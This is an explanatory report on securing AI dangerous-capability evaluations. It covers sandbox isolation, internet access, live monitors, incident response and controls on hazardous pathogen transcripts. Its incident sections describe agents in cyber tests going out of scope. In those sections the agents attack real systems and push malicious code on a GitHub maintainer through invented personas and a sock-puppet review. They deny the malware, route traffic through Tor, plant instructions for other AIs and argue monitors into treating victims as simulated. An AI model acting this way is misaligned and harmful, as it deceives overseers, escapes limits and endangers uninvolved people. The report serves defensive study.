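The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber-intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guidance applies to tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and to tests with reduced safeguards. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise the tests, and recommends that they have someone work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearsals of emergency shutdown.

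The directorate warns against relying only on instructions in a prompt or on a model's built-in safeguards. Instructions can still help a great deal. In experiments where OpenAI gave models the system prompt and supporting software from its public products, their tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100.

Even so, the same reduction applied to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would leave about seven. This estimate is rough because most of the 700 joined after reading other agents' messages, but one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds. Prompts are therefore a poor replacement for isolation, though they are useful alongside it.

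### Checking the barriers before each run

An automatic check can catch errors like Irregular's. Before a test starts, a small program inside the sandbox can try to contact several outside addresses, and the test should begin only if every attempt fails. The check has to run before every test. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear through human error or through several small changes, made over days or weeks, that are seemingly unrelated to security.

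The same check can compare every invented company name in the exercise with real internet domains. Using addresses that end in ".test" or ".example" is easier, because internet standards reserve those endings so that nobody can register them. Testers can also confirm that each task has a solution. Confirming this would have made the attack on Hugging Face less likely, since many of the agents involved had impossible tasks.

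A simple check covers only the routes that its designers thought of. OpenAI looked for others by using its strongest models to attack its new environment. The problems they found included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The company had already redesigned its defences with the July attack in mind, which suggests that a facility should expect its first design to have flaws. A facility with access only to weaker models would probably find fewer of them.

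### Whether to connect tests to the internet

Some testers think sealing off the sandbox makes the test worse. Lahav argues that testers need to get as close as possible to the real threat to measure a model's abilities, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools and study the target online. A model tested without these resources may fail at something it could do with them.

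The opposing view is that sandboxes should stay isolated, as technology firms have kept them for a generation so that malware and untested software can't harm anyone else. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) also points out that Irregular has an interest in the argument, because its own errors put models online. Irregular would look better if internet access became normal, though Lahav could still be right about realism.

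Each new test connected to the internet could harm someone new. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, says that models are already being tested on the internet, whether or not anyone intends it, and that the damage is done. That may be true of past tests, but it gives little reason to connect the next one.

Internet access can also make a test less accurate. ExploitGym is meant to measure whether a model can exploit a flaw by itself, but agents that got online spent much of their effort looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI did take the attack, which Hugging Face had not agreed to, as evidence that its models' attack skills work against real systems. An offline test would not have provided that evidence.

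Musheno argues that, after the recent failures, tests should not perfectly reproduce real networks, and evaluators should state what their results leave out. He wants the US Congress to fund secure cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack skills. A good range can include realistic defences and imitation websites, so it can provide much of the realism Lahav wants without real targets. It is less suitable for testing how well a model gathers information about a real organisation, because designers would have to invent everything the model might find.

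Lahav and others have suggested a compromise in which certain models get controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. One version gives the model saved copies of web pages, so it can read documentation but can't send anything to the sites it came from. OpenAI now limits high-risk tests to a service of this kind, and only for tasks that need it. Other research can use the service to fetch live pages if staff approve each case.

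A web cache needs the same protection as a package server, since it too may connect the sandbox to the outside. In May, agents used OpenAI's earlier cache, which was meant to give them controlled access to web content, to create a repository on Hugging Face. A cache for dangerous tests would be safer if staff filled it beforehand and then disconnected it from the internet.

AISI had allowed internet access in its cyber tests to give agents the tools an attacker would have. After agents used that access against real people in July 2026, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and reviewed its arrangements with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test design. It resumed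 most testing in the week of 1 October.

Better barriers may not be enough as models improve. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. This strengthens the case for allowing live internet access only as a last resort. A facility can start with an offline range and add saved web pages if the model seems to fail for lack of information. If a question still requires the live internet, the facility can restrict the model to named systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

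## Watching a test and stopping it

Limiting a model to a few named systems protects people only if testers can tell when it contacts others. Testers monitor the model by examining what it does while it works or afterwards. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), good monitoring can catch mistakes and unauthorised actions, and can trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a person.

Isolation limits what an agent can reach. Monitoring can still work when one of those limits fails or testers deliberately leave one out. Enclaves do much of their checking at the airlock, when a researcher asks to take a file out. An agent with a network connection can do harm without asking to release a file, so a test facility has to monitor what the agent does. It can monitor network traffic, read each action as the agent takes it, or search the transcripts later.

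| Method | What it sees | How fast it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alert | Where traffic goes and how much there is | Soon after unusual traffic starts | Harmful use of permitted sites |
| Live monitor | Each command, often with the model's reasoning | Before the command runs, if the monitor can block it | Harm spread over innocent-looking steps |
| Transcript search | Whole runs, and many of them at once | Days to months later | Runs that nobody thought to include |

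### The AI Security Institute's incident

In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Each run took place inside a virtual machine. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, a figure also given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed within the test in all 44 of their combined runs.

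In the worst run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found an open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. It also sent messages and files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to pick up. Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline from AISI's technical report.

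The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to post what looked like an independent review. AISI found no real-world harm from this, but acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. The maintainer was not part of the facility and had not agreed to take part in a test, and a facility can't assume that the next target will have someone as careful.

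AISI noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

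The response was quick, but the alert came about three days after the test began. AISI had permitted internet access, so the network monitoring was unlikely to flag ordinary visits to GitHub. If the agent had not used Tor, it might have continued for longer.

AISI attributes the conduct mainly to the agents' persistence with a hard task. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go out of scope to solve the task, but agents in other runs went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed. The prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several they were not, according to OpenAI (2026), but it gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had not thought such rules clearly necessary for models with alignment training. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and did not revisit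 that decision quickly enough as models improved.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. AISI had not expected anything so extensive or severe. Testers could reasonably have expected some stray contact with real systems without expecting an agent to invent reviewers. But even stray contact would have justified a monitor that could distinguish systems in scope from those outside it, and AISI did not have one.

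### Reading each action before it happens

A live monitor sits between the model and the software that carries out its commands. It can apply fixed rules, such as a list of permitted addresses, or it can be a second AI model that checks whether each command fits the test. Either way, it needs a description of what the test allows. AISI's network monitoring could detect that traffic was going through Tor, but a live monitor with the right instructions could have raised an alert when the agent first proposed a change to a stranger's project.

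Before resuming its tests in October, AISI added live monitoring meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. The institute describes its changes as one phase of continuing work. It cautions in its primer that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers don't understand their limits well, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

Anthropic built a similar monitor for its own tests in August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting online. If so, the classifier blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to continuously monitor the models' reasoning, actions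 and network traffic.

A live monitor judges so many actions that even a small error rate matters. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and the monitor flags one in every 10,000 harmless actions. It would then interrupt about 10% of harmless runs, or roughly 12 runs in a test the size of AISI's. Testers who see too many false alarms may start to ignore them, or loosen the rules until the monitor misses real attacks.

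A facility can reduce false alarms by passing doubtful cases to a slower, more careful check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the agents OpenAI uses internally. Probes first read signals inside the model as it runs. A second model then reviews suspicious activity, further AI agents investigate it, and people respond to the findings. Each extra step takes time, so a facility may need to hold a suspicious command until the review is finished.

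A long attack gives a monitor many chances to catch it. A monitor that notices only one harmful action in 10 still has an 88% chance of noticing at least one of 20, provided that its mistakes are unrelated. They may be related, because if the agent has a convincing explanation for its first harmful action, the same explanation may lead the monitor to miss the other 19.

Anthropic tested its monitors on its own past incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic (2026) reports that the model's reasoning led this monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. The live monitors' result is encouraging, but Anthropic built them when it already knew about most of these incidents,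 so the result doesn't show how well they would catch something new.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found the same sort of reasoning when they recreated AISI's test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. They found similar results in models from other developers.

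Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor would stop the model from using it to persuade the monitor, but would also remove useful evidence. In AISI's worst run, Mythos 5 planned to delay a comment from its second account so that it would read as independent feedback. Without the reasoning, the comment would have looked much more innocent. A facility could instead run two monitors, one that sees everything and one that sees only the commands and their results, and hold an action if either flags it. An experiment by Anthropic gives this some support. Separate copies of Mythos 5 saw results from the package incident one at a time, without the earlier context, and were much more likely than the original to recognise that a system was real.

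Future models may be harder to monitor by any of these methods. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent misbehaving and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### Searching past transcripts

Searching a transcript after a run is too late to prevent harm, but reviewers can use later events to interpret earlier ones. Creating a GitHub account, for instance, looks ordinary until the account endorses malicious code. Working out what happened in a long transcript may take a lot of time and expert knowledge. AISI's *Transect* (2026) introduces a free tool that turns a transcript into an interactive report, partly by having AI models interpret it. Those models can be wrong, so reviewers need to check the passages each judgement is based on.

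Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the runs ended. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching 141,006 past runs on 23 July and by the next day had found all three of the incidents it first reported.

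In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a test, and nobody noticed for about seven months. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including this one. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, which was preparing an independent review.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four suggests that the method works for incidents like them. The 98% that Claude did not review could still include an incident that left no obvious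 sign of internet access.

A smaller facility can check its transcripts more thoroughly. AISI had only 122 runs to check, so it could combine automated scanning with expert analysis of the full set. Larger facilities could have people read a random sample of the transcripts that an automatic search has cleared, to estimate how often the search misses something.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

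Monitoring prevents little harm if staff have to debate every alert. In June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after an alert, weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. A facility can avoid some of these debates by writing stop conditions before the test, including which events end a run automatically and who may end one on their own judgement.

Some conditions for stopping a run are easy to automate. A run in a sealed sandbox should end if the agent gets online, and a run with limited internet access should end if the agent contacts a system outside the agreed list. A run should also pause if its monitor stops working, because an agent that disabled the monitor could otherwise carry on unseen. A person needs to decide how to respond to less certain signs, such as an agent looking for passwords on a machine it is allowed to attack.

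One agent's breach may be a reason to stop the others too. In AISI's test, an agent left public messages inviting other agents to work with it, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Ending only the first agent's run would have left those messages available to the rest.

The agent also needs a way to stop. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A simple command that ends the run and alerts staff might have prevented this. Anthropic similarly recommends instructing the model in supervised escape tests to stop and report if it gets out.

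Testers can't rely on a model to use such a command. In one of Anthropic's July cases, a research model stopped attacking a company once it identified the company as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time.

Prompts can make it easier for a model to stop. Anthropic now wants every prompt to specify what is in and out of scope, and to phrase limits as instructions. In its incidents, the prompts stated that Claude had no internet access. This was false, and may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. An instruction not to use the internet would have been clear even though the connection was open.

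Stopped runs need their own category in the results. If testers count them as failures, a model that tries to access forbidden systems may look less capable than it is. If testers exclude them, the reported success rate covers only the runs in which the model stayed within the rules.

### What to do after an alert

An incident plan begins with stopping the runs, before anyone is sure how serious the problem is. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found signs that Claude might have been online, a day before it had identified all three incidents. Stopping immediately wastes some time and computing power if the test was harmless, but an agent left running may find another victim.

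Staff then isolate the machines, because programs that the agent started may keep running after the model stops. AISI quarantined its test environments and disabled all users' access to the tested models later the same day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Cutting a machine's network connection while leaving its disk and memory intact also helps preserve evidence, which is the next step.

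To preserve evidence, staff have to suspend any routine that wipes targets or deletes transcripts. Investigators need the transcript, the network records and the monitor's alerts, and they may need the exact version of the model. Anthropic's more detailed investigation depended on rerunning models from chosen points in the transcripts with parts of the evidence changed. That investigation led the company to revise its July account, which had relied heavily on what Claude said it believed and had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures.

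Deleting dangerous material soon after grading makes past incidents harder to find, though it is otherwise sensible. If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only 90 days, it would have had no record of the January incident to find in August. A facility could keep commands and network records longer than the most hazardous text, but investigators would then lose some of the model's reasoning.

Next, staff revoke credentials, starting with the passwords and access tokens the agent could have used inside the facility. They also need to close accounts it opened elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public view. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. If an agent has stolen a password, only the owner can replace it, which is one reason to tell the owner quickly.

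Victims often don't know they have been affected. Anthropic had identified its first three cases by Friday 24 July and notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. It had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had detected the activity. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day of the alert, but didn't tell OpenAI about its model's part until 3 August, six days later. A plan that lists contacts at each developer and at major services such as GitHub could shorten these delays. The first message can be brief, since the people affected can start changing passwords before investigators understand everything that happened.

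The facility then searches earlier runs, starting with those that used the same set-up, model or outside contractor. The January incident shows why staff should first list every test that could have been exposed, using network settings and billing records as well as transcripts. AISI also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

Deciding when to resume is hard because commercial deadlines and unfinished research both create pressure to restart early. OpenAI restarted in July, and its agents got out again within a day. AISI took about nine weeks to make the changes it had required before resuming its highest-risk tests. Anthropic restarted its internal cyber tests once it had deployed its new classifier, scanned recent runs and moved its high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation. Both organisations arranged for METR to review what had happened, but neither required that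 review to be finished before restarting.

A good final check before a restart is to replay the incident in a sealed copy of the environment. The monitor should stop the run at the first action that broke the rules. If it stops the run only at the tenth, the facility has improved its monitoring but isn't yet ready to give the same test internet access.

### Protecting the logs

A monitor that reads everything an agent does also tends to copy it. An exploit may appear in the transcript, the monitor's log, an alert on someone's phone and the investigator's notes, so deleting the original leaves the other copies in place. The logs therefore need the same protection as the outputs, including the same limits on who may read them and how long the facility keeps them.

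The records of an incident may be more sensitive than the test itself, because they can contain real passwords and describe weaknesses that the victims haven't yet fixed. In July, Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations involved. Searching millions of transcripts carries similar risks, because whoever runs the search needs access to all of them.

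An alert can usually be limited to the number of the run, the rule the agent broke and how urgent the problem is. Staff can read the details inside the facility. If the monitor is an AI model, it should also run inside the facility, because a monitor reached over the internet would send hazardous material out of the building every time it checked an action.

The monitor also needs protection from what it reads. AISI's agents planted instructions for other AI systems to follow, and an AI monitor might follow them too. Letting the monitor only block a command, end a run or call a person would limit the damage if an agent misled it.

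## Controlling who can read pathogen and chemical protocols

An expert who grades a written procedure for growing a virus or making a nerve agent can memorise it, photograph the screen or retype the text at home. The barriers and monitors that contain an exploit do little to prevent this, so protection depends on who reads the text, where they read it and how long the facility keeps it.

Memorisation is a more serious problem for protocols than for the data held in enclaves. A researcher who memorises a few rows of a health database has taken very little of it, but a protocol may fit on two pages, and a skilled reader may be missing only one or two of its details.

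### The list of 40,000 toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, had to improvise rules for handling a list of molecules that its AI program, MegaSyn, predicted would be toxic. The company uses MegaSyn to propose new medicines, and the program normally avoids such molecules. For a Swiss conference on how new technology could contribute to chemical and biological weapons, the company's researchers made it favour toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, according to the company's 2022 paper, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The list included VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents known, and many new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic than VX.

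Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the study showed how easily someone could redirect such a program, not that the molecules were toxic. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line and decided not to narrow the list any further.

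They encrypted the list and kept it on a computer with no internet connection. In March 2022, White House staff asked for a copy during a video call, and Ekins refused. He told Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that he also turned down other scientists because he feared chemists would look for the molecules that were easiest to make. The Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the paper before the authors submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers then cut details beyond those the authors had already removed.

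These precautions protected the list of molecules better than the method for generating it. Fabio Urbina, who ran the program, told The Verge that someone with the right skills could probably build something similar in a good weekend of work. He and his co-authors acknowledged in their paper that they could erase the molecules but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". Similarly, if a test facility deletes a dangerous answer but keeps the model that wrote it, anyone who can use the model without its safeguards can ask again. The facility therefore has to restrict access to the model as well as to the transcripts.

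The list was on Urbina's machine, and Ekins decided who could have it. That can work for one file at a small company. A facility with hundreds of transcripts needs written rules that still work after staff leave.

### One transcript from creation to destruction

When a harmless stand-in cannot settle the question, testers may have a model without safeguards write a procedure for growing a dangerous virus. As a first control, the testing software should save the transcript directly to protected storage, without showing it on an ordinary screen. If the tester uses the model over the internet, a second copy may remain in the developer's logs, so the two organisations need to agree beforehand which records each will keep.

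The software attaches a hazard label, which determines who may open the file and when the facility will destroy it. The simplest method is to base the label on the question, because the label is then ready before the model answers. An expert can lower it later. But a mild question may produce a dangerous answer, which would get too low a label. Giving everything the highest label avoids this, but staff may stop taking the label seriously.

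The next control is encrypted storage, with the keys kept apart from the files so that the people who maintain the disks can't read the files. This protection is weakest when somebody opens a file, because the computer has to decrypt it first. Special hardware can hide data from a system's administrators while a program is using it. However, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) caution in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research process is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. Carelessness can also defeat encryption. The threats that Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* include an evaluator who leaves login details in an unsecured place and a shared test system that exposes one team's data to another.

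A coordinator, who does not need to read the answer, assigns it to a virologist. The virologist's account should open only that file and lose access when the work is done. Busy staff may be tempted to give every grader the whole folder, or may forget to close the accounts of people who have left. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recommend automatic expiry and a checklist for departures, among other measures, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London.

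The grader views the transcript on a remote screen. The file stays on the server, which sends only a picture of the text and blocks copying and printing. Enclaves also have rules about how users behave. Statistics Denmark's *Rules for working with microdata* allow work from home but not on trains or in cafés. Users may not photograph or transcribe anything, and have to log out whenever they leave the screen, even briefly. They may show the screen only to people with access to the same project.

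Nobody can see whether a user working at home breaks the rule against photographs. For the most dangerous transcripts, a supervised room with phones left outside is much safer, although graders still leave with whatever they remember. If they want a second opinion on a doubtful step, quoting it in an email would take it out of the facility. Statistics Denmark forbids real data even in emails to its own support staff and tells users to invent an example. An invented example is little help to a grader who needs to know whether a particular step would work, so the facility should have a second vetted expert available.

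An access log records who opened the transcript and when. Software can search the log for unusual behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a surge in downloads shortly before someone leaves their job. Such alerts work better for large datasets than for protocols, because a reader can learn a short protocol in one ordinary viewing.

A grader's comments can be hazardous. If a virologist writes that one step would fail and explains how to fix it, the comment has improved the protocol. A form with fixed choices, such as "missing", "wrong" or "correct" for each element, avoids this but loses the reasons behind the grade. If the facility needs the reasons, it should label them at least as restrictively as the transcript. Graded answers also become more dangerous in bulk, because someone could use hundreds of protocols marked right or wrong to train a model to write better ones.

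The facility needs to keep transcripts long enough to correct grading errors and investigate incidents. It can set a destruction date at the start and require a written reason for any extension. Files often outlast the project that produced them, so each one needs a named owner who hands over responsibility for it before leaving. Hurel and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators have policies for how they store, send and retain transcripts, and that contracts with developers require the transcripts to be destroyed.

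Destroying the encryption key makes every copy locked with that key unreadable, including forgotten backups. It does not affect photographs, a grader's notes or the developer's log. Before closing the file, the owner should therefore ask everyone who had access, including the developer, to confirm in writing that they have kept nothing. Their confirmation is not proof, but asking for it may uncover a forgotten copy.

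### Choosing the readers

A test facility can take its basic admission rules from enclaves, which give each trained, named user access for an approved project. Tlaie and Farrell describe suitable training from the auditing profession, with case studies of mishandled information, simulated breaches and a clear way to report a suspected leak. They add that confidentiality agreements should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. This matters in AI testing because a grader may be one of the few people outside the developer who know that a model is dangerous.

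Enclaves mostly need researchers who will be careful, but a test facility also has to consider whether someone might use or sell what they read. Checks could cover a person's identity, employment, past conduct and any financial or political pressure on them. The facility should repeat these checks regularly because people's circumstances change.

The people who can best judge a protocol are also the ones who can best use it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Radiolab that the 2022 list was like the ingredients for a cake that only a top chef with a full kitchen could make. Expert graders come closer to having the necessary skill than anyone else on the staff, though an experienced virologist may learn little from an answer they could have written themselves. An engineer who maintains the servers would learn more but be less able to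 act on it. The facility should vet its graders most strictly and arrange the engineers' work so that they never need to read the text.

Keeping the number of readers small is important even if all of them pass the checks. If each reader had a 1 in 200 chance of mishandling a transcript, by accident or on purpose, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1.5% with three readers and about 9.5% with 20. The true figure for each reader is unknown, but the overall risk rises with every person added.

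Vetting can take longer than the test itself. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The typical ONS project takes 50 working days to approve. A facility that began vetting graders when a model arrived would finish after the model's release. It needs a standing group of vetted experts and a set of test types approved in advance, so that when a model arrives, it only has to check briefly why that model needs a particular test.

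### Splitting a protocol between graders

Even a well-vetted reader may be dishonest, so splitting the protocol among several graders limits what any one of them can take. If a rubric has 14 elements, for example, one grader can see the passages about the first five, another the next five and a third the last four.

Each grader should always get the same part of an answer. If the software assigned the three parts at random, a grader who marked ten answers to the same question would have about a 95% chance of seeing all three. The parts would come from different answers, but an expert might be able to combine them.

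Splitting a protocol among graders makes the grades less reliable, because two steps may each look correct but not work together, and a grader who sees only one of them would not notice. Splitting also offers little protection if the danger is concentrated in a single difficult step, since the grader who gets that step sees most of the hazardous information. Anyone who divides up the text has to read all of it, so a program inside the facility should do this where possible.

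A facility can test whether splitting works by having a senior expert read a small sample of complete protocols. If the expert's verdicts usually match the combined grades, the facility can split the rest. If they don't, it will have to let a few people read complete protocols, under closer supervision.

Two-person access is one way to supervise the custodians of a protocol file. Secret sharing enforces it by dividing the encryption key so that no custodian can open the file alone. Suppose the key is 7. The facility draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives three custodians its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two custodians can work out the line and find the key at *x* = 0. A single custodian has only one point, and lines with many different keys pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about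 the key. Because any two shares are enough, the facility can still open the file if one custodian is ill.

Two people should also be in the room while the file is open. The second can be a supervisor who watches the grader but can't see the screen, which avoids adding another reader. This fails if the two conspire, or if the supervisor stops paying attention after months without incident. Changing the pairs regularly makes both less likely. Two-person access takes so much staff time that most facilities would probably reserve it for complete protocols with the highest hazard label.

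### Where to run the test

Testing at the developer's premises keeps the model and the transcripts in one place. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the most secure option but think it is not yet feasible as a general arrangement, partly because governments may suspect foreign evaluators of spying. They suggest voluntary visits until there is an international agreement. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including rooms for reading documents, escorts and personnel screening, although these take up the developer's staff time.

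The main drawback is that evaluators lose some independence. A developer that can see their questions could train its next model to do well on them, and evaluators who leave without the transcripts can't recheck their grades if the developer disputes the result. Secret sharing could help with the second problem. The transcripts could stay on the premises, encrypted with a key that the developer and the evaluator can use only together. Someone both trust could hold a third share in case one side refuses.

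An outside evaluator working from its own offices has more independence but adds to the places that must be secured. The RUSI framework by Hurel and colleagues concerns this arrangement. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project that Google supported, and excludes government evaluators. It adopts three levels of access from Charnock and colleagues. At the lowest, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its answers. The middle level adds a partial view of the model's workings and often the ability to fine-tune it, and the highest gives full access.

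The framework then rates the risks of each kind of access. For evaluation data and results, it rates accidental exposure as a high risk and weaponisation, meaning use of the material to cause real harm, as a low one. The low rating is reasonable for a table of scores, but not for a folder of workable protocols. The framework is mainly about protecting the developer's model, and it presents its ratings as indicative. A facility that handles pathogen text would need to rate that text separately.

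Many of the framework's controls are still useful for hazardous text, including screening staff, assessing an evaluator's security before granting access, and requiring evaluators to report a dangerous capability to the developer within an agreed number of hours. Hurel and colleagues also note that Meta sent LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023, after which the complete model appeared on a public file-sharing network. Approving the recipients gave little protection once they had copies. An outside evaluator should therefore have its graders read the text where it is stored and never send them copies.

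Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. The US government refocused the center on national security in 2025. The White House had completed a new testing framework by August 2026, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that it is voluntary and consists of cybersecurity assessments. The framework does not settle how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

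A classified government facility can offer the strongest protection for text, with security-cleared staff, guarded rooms and criminal penalties for leaks. Its experts may also be able to compare a model's answers with secret records of past weapons programmes. But the developer has to hand over the model's files or let the facility connect to its servers. Many good virologists lack the clearance to take part, and the public may never learn the result. Some people will also be unwilling to give a government such material, as Ekins was in 2022.

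A classified facility seems best for the few tests that need classified information or complete protocols for the most dangerous agents. Using it for every test would exclude too many experts. Developers and outside evaluators can do most other testing if they have supervised rooms and a small group of vetted graders.

### Grading biological data by hazard

A facility that labels transcripts needs a scale. Bloomfield and colleagues propose one for a related purpose, deciding who may use new pathogen data to train AI models. Their Biosecurity Data Levels run from 0 to 4 and do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

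| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is most biology | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities and hardware keys |
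| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approved uses, with an enclave |
| 4 | Enhanced forms of such traits, in viruses that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, with an enclave |

The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with one of the proposal's authors, estimates that the proposal would restrict 1% of biological data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues also argued for such controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026). *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a separate proposal from the biosecurity group NTI|bio to apply tiers to biological AI tools instead of data.

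Some early evidence suggests that restricting data would work. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left data on certain viruses out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. When some of the proposal's authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it became better at predicting withheld sequences from such viruses. But the levels assume that data on what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revision if these predictions become good enough.

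Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The exception is sensible, but it depends on officials recognising the outbreak quickly, and they may not know how serious it is in the first weeks.

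The levels grade data by what a model could learn from it, so they can't be used directly as labels for transcripts. A transcript's label should reflect what a person could do after reading it. A transcript with a complete procedure for growing a mild virus may deserve a lower label than one that supplies a single missing step for growing a pandemic virus.

The proposal's advice on writing rules is easier to apply to AI evaluations. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research policies that ask scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because the standard is vague. Their own levels use the same phrase, but they want an expert board to replace it with specific viral families, types of data and quantities. A test facility could base its labels on a list of agents and on how many elements of a working protocol a model's answer contains.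 Such a rule is easy to apply consistently but would overlook agents that aren't on the list, so graders need the power to raise a label.

### Whether secrecy hides mistakes

Restricting who can read transcripts also limits who can find errors in the test. Charnock and colleagues argue that when outside evaluators have too little access, information and time, they may miss dangerous abilities or overestimate them. Too little access to transcripts probably has the same effect. For example, experts had to read the answers themselves to show that the automatic grader in *FUSE* overstated the danger.

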